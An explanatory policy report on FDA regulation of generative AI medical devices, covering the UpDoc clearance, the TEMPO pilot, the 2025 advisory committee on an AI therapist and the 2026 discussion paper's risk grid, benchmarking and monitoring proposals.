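The FDA's 2024 definition covers devices in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality". Whether UpDoc contradicts the FDA's position depends largely on how one reads "integral".

On one reading, the FDA's statement covers only devices in which the model makes the clinical decision. The statement can then stand, because a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose in UpDoc. Patients can also enter their data by hand, so the app could still do its main job without the conversation. The FDA's use of the 510(k) route also supports this reading. In 2024 the agency expected a generative device to raise different safety questions from a conventional predicate, which would normally rule out 510(k) clearance. Its reviewers accepted d-Nav as UpDoc's predicate, so they evidently didn't think the conversation raised such questions.

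The other reading is that relying on the model to converse is enough to make the product a generative AI device. The FDA's statement is then hard to maintain, because the agency counts generative AI as integral if it directly enables a device's output. UpDoc's patients can receive their new instructions from the agent, by voice or chat. If an LLM composes those replies, its text is the output the patient acts on. Vakili describes a system that "calls the patient, messages the patient", and a patient who uses it only that way would get no dose without the conversation. The FDA also can't easily treat the agent as a separate product, since its own decision summary lists the Conversation Service as part of the device.

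UpDoc might use the LLM only to understand patients and answer them with prewritten sentences. The LLM would then affect the output less directly, but it would still supply the data for the dose. The device might also still count as generative AI even if it generated no text. In its 2024 briefing paper, the FDA called a product that identifies tumor tissue generative because of the model it was built on.

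The second reading fits the definition better, because "output or functionality" is broader than "clinical decision". The first is closer to how the FDA seems to have reviewed the device. Under the agency's broader 2023 wording, there would be little dispute, since UpDoc's maker says the device uses LLMs. STAT News asked in a headline quoted by IntuitionLabs, "Is the LLM an interface or the decision-maker?" The distinction matters for safety, but a device uses an LLM in either case.

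The FDA has not publicly explained the discrepancy. MedTech Dive published the government's denial in the same article as comments from Vakili, whom it introduced as the head of a company using "agentic AI" for follow-up between visits. The article did not mention UpDoc's clearance. The spokesperson may have been applying the narrow reading, or may not have had UpDoc in mind.

The answer matters in practice because other companies can now cite UpDoc as a predicate. McGuireWoods sees the clearance as evidence of a viable route for software with patient-facing LLMs, though it expects future decisions to depend on what each product does. Steptoe predicts that each new product will give the model "a little more of the decision". If the FDA keeps to the narrow reading, several such devices could reach the market before the agency counts one as generative.

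Rohit Chandra, chief digital officer at the Cleveland Clinic, said FDA clearance "was an important factor" in the decision to pilot UpDoc, according to IntuitionLabs. The FDA cleared software that gives insulin instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes, under a plan set by their doctor. The company's launch announcement goes further than the FDA's documents, describing a platform that also arranges lab orders and coordinates with care teams, and agents that complete tasks "autonomously".

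### Foundation models and breakthrough designations

Some other FDA decisions are weaker evidence that the agency has authorized generative AI. The radiology companies Aidoc and DeepHealth have clearances for detection software built on foundation models. This software marks suspected findings on a scan and doesn't have to generate text. Whether it counts as generative under the FDA's tumor example depends on the underlying model, since some foundation models for images only learn to represent images and can't produce them.

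A device that writes reports isn't necessarily generative either. *DeepHealth gets FDA nod for AI tool that reads ultrasounds, creates reports* (Reuter, 2026) described a newly cleared tool that detects and characterizes lesions on breast ultrasound scans and automates the report. Radiologists describe such lesions in a standard vocabulary, so software can produce a usable report by filling in a form. The headline alone doesn't show that DeepHealth's tool contains a generative model.

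Aidoc, RecovryAI and Cognita, a subsidiary of Radiology Partners, hold breakthrough designations. These are clearly not authorizations, because they don't permit a company to sell its product. The three companies' products are much more clearly generative than UpDoc, and if the FDA authorized any of them, its count of generative AI devices would no longer be zero under either reading of "integral".

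Prof. Valmed, an LLM tool that supports clinicians' decisions, received certification as a medical device in Europe in 2025. The LLM is the core of the product, not just an interface to a calculator. The European certification doesn't show that the FDA is slower, because a similar tool in the United States might meet the criteria for the clinical decision support exemption and go on sale without FDA authorization.

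### Limbic and the TEMPO pilot

The FDA's TEMPO pilot lets patients use some devices before the agency authorizes them. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* page, a company can ask the agency not to enforce the requirements for premarket authorization, informed consent and ethics review. In return, the company reports on how the device performs, for example every six months. The FDA expects to take up to about ten manufacturers in each of four areas of care, and it excludes devices that could pose a serious risk to patients.

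The permission applies only within ACCESS, a Medicare payment model for chronic conditions that include diabetes, depression and anxiety. A company still needs authorization to offer its device for the same purpose elsewhere. The FDA also expects participants to apply for authorization eventually, using the data from the pilot.

Limbic's voice therapy agent in the pilot, Unpacked, holds scheduled 20-minute phone sessions. Clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts in real time and can take over, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, said the company had submitted more than 100 pages of documents, including nine peer-reviewed studies, to be selected.

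Generative AI is integral to Unpacked because the conversation is the treatment. The FDA has not authorized Unpacked, however, so the agency's statement is correct about this product. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* argues that by admitting Unpacked to the pilot, the FDA agreed there was "sufficient clinical evidence to put it on the market". That is true only in a limited sense. For the pilot, the FDA asks for data showing that a device is adequately safe and for "a reasonable expectation" that it could benefit patients, and it leaves the case for authorization until later.

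The pilot may also be open to legal challenge. Before the pilot began accepting companies, FDA Law Blog's *You Better Move Fast* (2025) questioned whether the FDA has the statutory authority to let some devices onto the market without authorization while requiring authorization for similar devices outside the pilot.

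## How might generative AI devices be regulated?

The FDA has not settled how to regulate generative AI devices. In November 2025 it consulted its advisory committee about AI therapists, one difficult kind of product. In August 2026 it asked the public about a scheme for generative devices in general.

### An AI therapist for depression

On November 6, 2025, the committee discussed a hypothetical app, built on an LLM, that talks like a human therapist. In the scenario, a doctor has diagnosed an adult with major depressive disorder. The patient is often tearful and keeps refusing therapy, but is willing to try software. The doctor prescribes the app, and the patient uses it alone at home.

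The FDA then changed the product step by step. First, the maker drops the prescription requirement and sells the app over the counter to people with a diagnosis. Next, the app diagnoses depression on its own in people who have never seen a clinician about it. Then it diagnoses and treats several conditions related to sadness. Finally, the FDA asked what would change if the users were 21 or younger.

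Craven (2025), in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel*, reported that some panel members thought the prescription version could help people who were waiting for a clinician. Omer Liran of Cedars-Sinai Medical Center said it could reach communities with little or no care, but he also listed the risks of invented statements, wrong diagnoses, bad advice, missed emotional cues, bias and security breaches.

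The members grew more uneasy with each change. Wayne Goodman, who chairs psychiatry at Baylor College of Medicine, wanted regular reports even on the prescription app, since he would have written the prescription. He said the over-the-counter version "would make me very nervous", and he would limit it to mild depression. Liran pointed out that the app would not call 911 if a user might self-harm. On children, the committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, said the members were "so concerned that we don't know what to say".

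For an over-the-counter app, they wanted randomized trials run by someone other than the developer. Ray Dorsey of the Atria Health and Research Institute also wanted "years of safety data across thousands of individuals", because hundreds of thousands of people would use it. The arithmetic supports him. If none of 3,000 trial participants comes to serious harm, researchers can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. Among 300,000 users, that could still mean serious harm to up to 300 people.

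Choosing a control group for trials of mental health chatbots is hard. People in mental health trials often improve on a placebo, so the FDA usually expects a sham device that matches the real one in everything except the therapeutic element. But a sham chatbot that only makes friendly conversation about films may still help someone who is lonely. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, suggested comparing the device with a drug, a walk, or a chatbot that discusses something non-medical. He also wanted developers to assume the worst case and prove that their chatbot avoids it.

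### A discussion paper, not guidance

Nine months later the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. On its page for the paper, the agency states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes.

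Many companies had expected draft guidance rather than a discussion paper, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. In the meantime, it made policy through individual decisions, such as authorizing the first change control plans in about 2020, before Congress had given it explicit power to. Something similar could happen with generative AI, which would give decisions like the UpDoc clearance more weight than the agency may have intended.

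Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, a post on the FDA Law Blog, thinks the ideas for testing generative AI devices before sale fit existing processes, but those for monitoring them afterwards may need new authority. In Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*, some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. States license doctors in the United States, so if software does the same job, it isn't obvious where the FDA's responsibility ends and a state medical board's begins.

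### The risk grid

The FDA would place each software function on a grid with two axes. The first axis measures how independently the software acts. At the lowest level, the software gives non-directive information, such as a score for the risk of a future heart attack. At the next level, it directs someone to act, such as by telling a patient to go to the emergency department. At higher levels, the software takes action itself, under a clinician's supervision or, at the top, with full autonomy. The second axis measures how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

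Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists the agency's examples for the grid. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Advising whether chest pain warrants an emergency visit and advising on adjusting long-acting insulin both rank high, even though the software only supplies information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

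Other details can change where a product falls on the grid. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA may consider a tool riskier if patients use it, because they are less able to judge the answer. The agency also describes a conversation that starts with general information and gradually turns into instructions. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive. A chatbot would count as unsafe if it sent everyone to the emergency department or if it sent no one.

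Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, an international standard for managing device risks that combines the probability of harm with its severity. With less supervision, a wrong output is more likely to cause harm. But the grid doesn't account for how often the software is wrong, and an autonomous tool that is almost never wrong could be safer than one that only gives advice but is often wrong. This omission is tolerable if the FDA uses the grid only to decide how much evidence to ask for.

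The FDA hasn't said how much evidence it would require. Covington points out that the agency's paper doesn't match regions of the grid to amounts of evidence or to the three existing device classes. The paper also doesn't settle which functions are devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but says neither companies nor reviewers have a consistent basis for placing a product on them. It fears that a small change in wording could greatly change the regulatory burden, so that companies would design around the boundaries instead of the risk. It wants objective criteria and worked examples.

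The Chamber also objects to treating patient-facing software as riskier by default, because a tool that suggests something to raise at the next appointment differs from one that tells a patient to change their medication now. This is a fair point if the patient sees a doctor before acting on the suggestion, but otherwise the FDA's concern stands.

### Examining a device like a doctor

Nobody can test every input a generative device might receive. The FDA is therefore considering a "competency-based" approach, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* compares its two parts to a doctor's board exams and supervised practice.

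The exam part is benchmarking, meaning standard tests that don't involve patient care. The company would test the finished product, because its prompts, safeguards and interface all affect how the underlying model performs. Innolitics lists ten elements of benchmarking. Three concern safety: recognizing emergencies, staying within the intended use under pressure from a user, and expressing uncertainty. Refusing too often also counts as failure. Four concern clinical skill: knowledge, gathering information, calculation and communication. Two concern whether performance holds up across rephrased questions and different groups of users, and the tenth applies only to agents.

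People grading the answers would have to be independent of both the device company and the model's developer, and the FDA would expect the same of an LLM grader. The agency also asks whether outside organizations could keep secret test sets, because a model may have seen public test questions during training.

Clinical confirmation, the second part, could take five forms, which the FDA ranks by rigor and by how much they expose patients:

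- **Retrospective evaluation:** the company runs the device on real data from past patients.
- **Shadow deployment:** the device runs during live care, but its output doesn't affect treatment.
- **Standardized patients:** trained actors play patients and use the device.
- **Clinician adjudication:** clinicians judge its output on real cases, sometimes without knowing where the output came from.
- **Prospective study:** researchers enroll patients and follow what happens, in some cases in a randomized trial.

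The FDA says that not every device would need a prospective study.

Lenz remarks that benchmarking and clinical confirmation "essentially describe verification and validation". Verification is the established term for checking that a device meets its specification, and validation is the term for checking that it meets its users' needs. New names could confuse companies that already document their testing under the old ones. Lenz finds the methods reasonable, however. The proposal also adds shared tests, which would let reviewers compare scores across products.

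Her more serious objection is that the FDA doesn't explain how to write requirements for a product whose output varies. A company should set its pass mark before testing, based on what the device has to do. The FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a clinician panel or the performance of a median clinician, for example, but someone still has to decide what result counts as a pass. They would have to decide, for instance, whether a device may miss slightly more fractures than the median radiologist if it falsely reports fewer. Digital Health Insights noted that human clinicians don't face a fixed limit on mistakes either.

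The Chamber rejects the analogy with doctors more broadly. It wants companies to show that a device performs specific tasks safely, without implying "human-like or generalized competence". This is reasonable because examiners can infer a lot from a doctor's exam result only when the doctor has also spent years treating patients under supervision. A language model's exam result shows much less, as Rajpurkar's tests with simulated patients suggested. Unlike a doctor's abilities, a model's can also change overnight when its supplier releases an update.

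The FDA and the Chamber are closer in practice than the word "competency" suggests. Gathering information and recognizing when a patient needs more urgent care are on both the Chamber's list of tasks and the FDA's list of ten elements. The FDA also plans to choose elements according to each device's intended use. The analogy would do harm mainly if a company advertised its product as having passed the same test as a doctor.

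### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after

The FDA is considering "whether it is appropriate to accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes three kinds of monitoring. A company could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and whenever the model changes. Independent clinicians could review samples of real inputs and outputs. The company could also watch for drift, a gradual loss of performance as patients, data or the model change. The FDA also asks whether a second AI system could do some of this work, and who would check that system.

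Innolitics argues strongly for relying less on studies before sale and more on monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before sale measures one version on one group of patients, and that its cost can bankrupt a company before the product earns anything. Monitoring continues while the product is in use and catches failures nobody predicted. Innolitics sells help with this kind of work, but its point about the limits of studying a single version is sound for software that keeps changing.

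The drawback is that the first patients face risks that a longer study might have found. How much this matters depends on the kind of failure. If a tool often gets a measurement wrong, reviewers will probably notice within weeks and the company can fix it. If a therapy chatbot mishandles a suicidal user, the harm is irreversible, and the company may never learn of it because the user stops writing. Dorsey's demand for years of data before an over-the-counter launch is close to the opposite of what Innolitics wants. Lenz adds that the FDA's guidance on weighing benefits and risks has offered to accept later data in place of some earlier evidence, but that the agency has been reluctant to do so in practice.

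Someone also has to monitor the devices. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups told the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance, saying the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. Califf's doubts about hospitals' ability to validate AI support their position. Kellie Owens, the NYU ethicist, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well, but said "that's not always happening" and that hospitals should still vet what they use.

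Developers know more about the model, but the hospital has the records that show what happened to the patient. A company that evaluates its own product also has an incentive to rate it favorably. The advisory committee favored shared responsibility in 2024, which seems unavoidable for collecting the data. Developers could still be held accountable for the results, as the provider groups requested.

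### Two products on the grid

The FDA has not said how much evidence any particular product would need. The two examples below are a tool that drafts chest X-ray reports for a radiologist and a therapy chatbot that people use without supervision. Their placements and the evidence listed for them are guesses based on the paper and the committee's advice.

| | X-ray report drafter | Unsupervised therapy chatbot |
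|---|---|---|
| Independence | Low to middle: a specialist checks each draft against the image | High: the conversation is the treatment |
| Harm from a wrong output | Potentially severe, for example a missed collapsed lung | Potentially severe, for example a missed suicide risk |
| Most relevant benchmarks | Accuracy of findings, measurements, consistency on repeated runs | Recognizing a crisis, staying in scope, long conversations |
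| Clinical confirmation | Past X-rays, then shadow deployment, then a study of radiologists using the drafts | Actors as patients, then an independent randomized trial |
| Monitoring | Radiologists' corrections, plus independent review of a sample | Clinicians' review of conversations, alerts and follow-up of users |

Both products could do severe harm, so the difference in evidence comes mostly from the radiologist's review. It is therefore important to test whether the radiologist catches errors. Shadow deployment can't show this, because the radiologist never sees the draft and so can't be misled by it. The FDA recognizes the general problem and suggests testing the human and the AI together for some devices.

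Old data are less useful for testing the chatbot than for testing the X-ray software. An X-ray stays the same whatever the software writes about it, but a patient's replies depend on what the chatbot says, so past therapy transcripts can't show how a conversation with it would have gone. Actors playing patients can respond to the chatbot, but they can't show whether real patients would get better or worse over three months, so a trial would still be necessary.

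The FDA also asks whether to compare some devices with the care a patient would otherwise get, which may be none. For the committee's hypothetical patient, who refuses therapy, that standard would be easy to meet. It would also be misleading if the app drew people away from human therapists.

### Foundation models and agents

Device companies often know little about the foundation models they build on, so the FDA suggests that a model's developer could send the details directly to the agency in a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". The agency would keep the file confidential, and device companies could refer to it with the developer's permission. In MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a partner at Morrison Foerster, compared this to drug review, where the maker of a gel capsule can tell the FDA what is in the capsule without telling the drug company.

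According to Innolitics, the FDA would like such a file to cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care, and commitments to give notice of updates. The file would not authorize the model for any use, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) explains, and the device company would still have to prove that its own product is safe and effective.

This could help the smaller companies Radman was worried about, but it is voluntary. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose", and a general-purpose developer may earn little from medical devices. But Innolitics suggests that a file could be a selling point. A file goes out of date when the model changes, so the agency asks how device companies should detect updates, for example through contracts or technical controls. Depending on the change, the company might only need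 to document it or might need FDA authorization first.

The FDA raises separate questions about agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out several steps using other software. An error in an early step can affect all the later ones before anyone checks the work. The tenth benchmark element would test whether an agent detects when a tool has failed and stops for human approval before an irreversible step. The agency has not proposed separate rules for agents, and some of them may not be medical devices.

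### The comments and what has happened since

The public sent more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). Commenters included patients, providers and device firms, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The American Medical Association (AMA) called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. That fits most of what the FDA has proposed, and the disagreements are over who does the work and how strict the tests should be.

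Some of those disagreements predate the paper. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* that AdvaMed thought the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market. Companies with products under way seem less worried. Aidoc's chief executive, Elad Walach, told MedTech Dive in September that guidance would be helpful but not critical. UpDoc's Vakili praised the paper and said that without FDA leadership companies would face a patchwork of rules, or a backlash after bad actors caused harm.

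Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, including those not marketed for health. The proposals would not provide it, because the FDA, in its words, "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices".

At a Boston conference on October 20, the day after comments closed, American and British regulators discussed their work on frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. In early November, Reuter's article still described the FDA as planning to develop its policy. The FDA's device center has listed guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices as "under construction", but the health department did not tell MedTech Dive whether it was working on a policy for generative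 AI in mental health.
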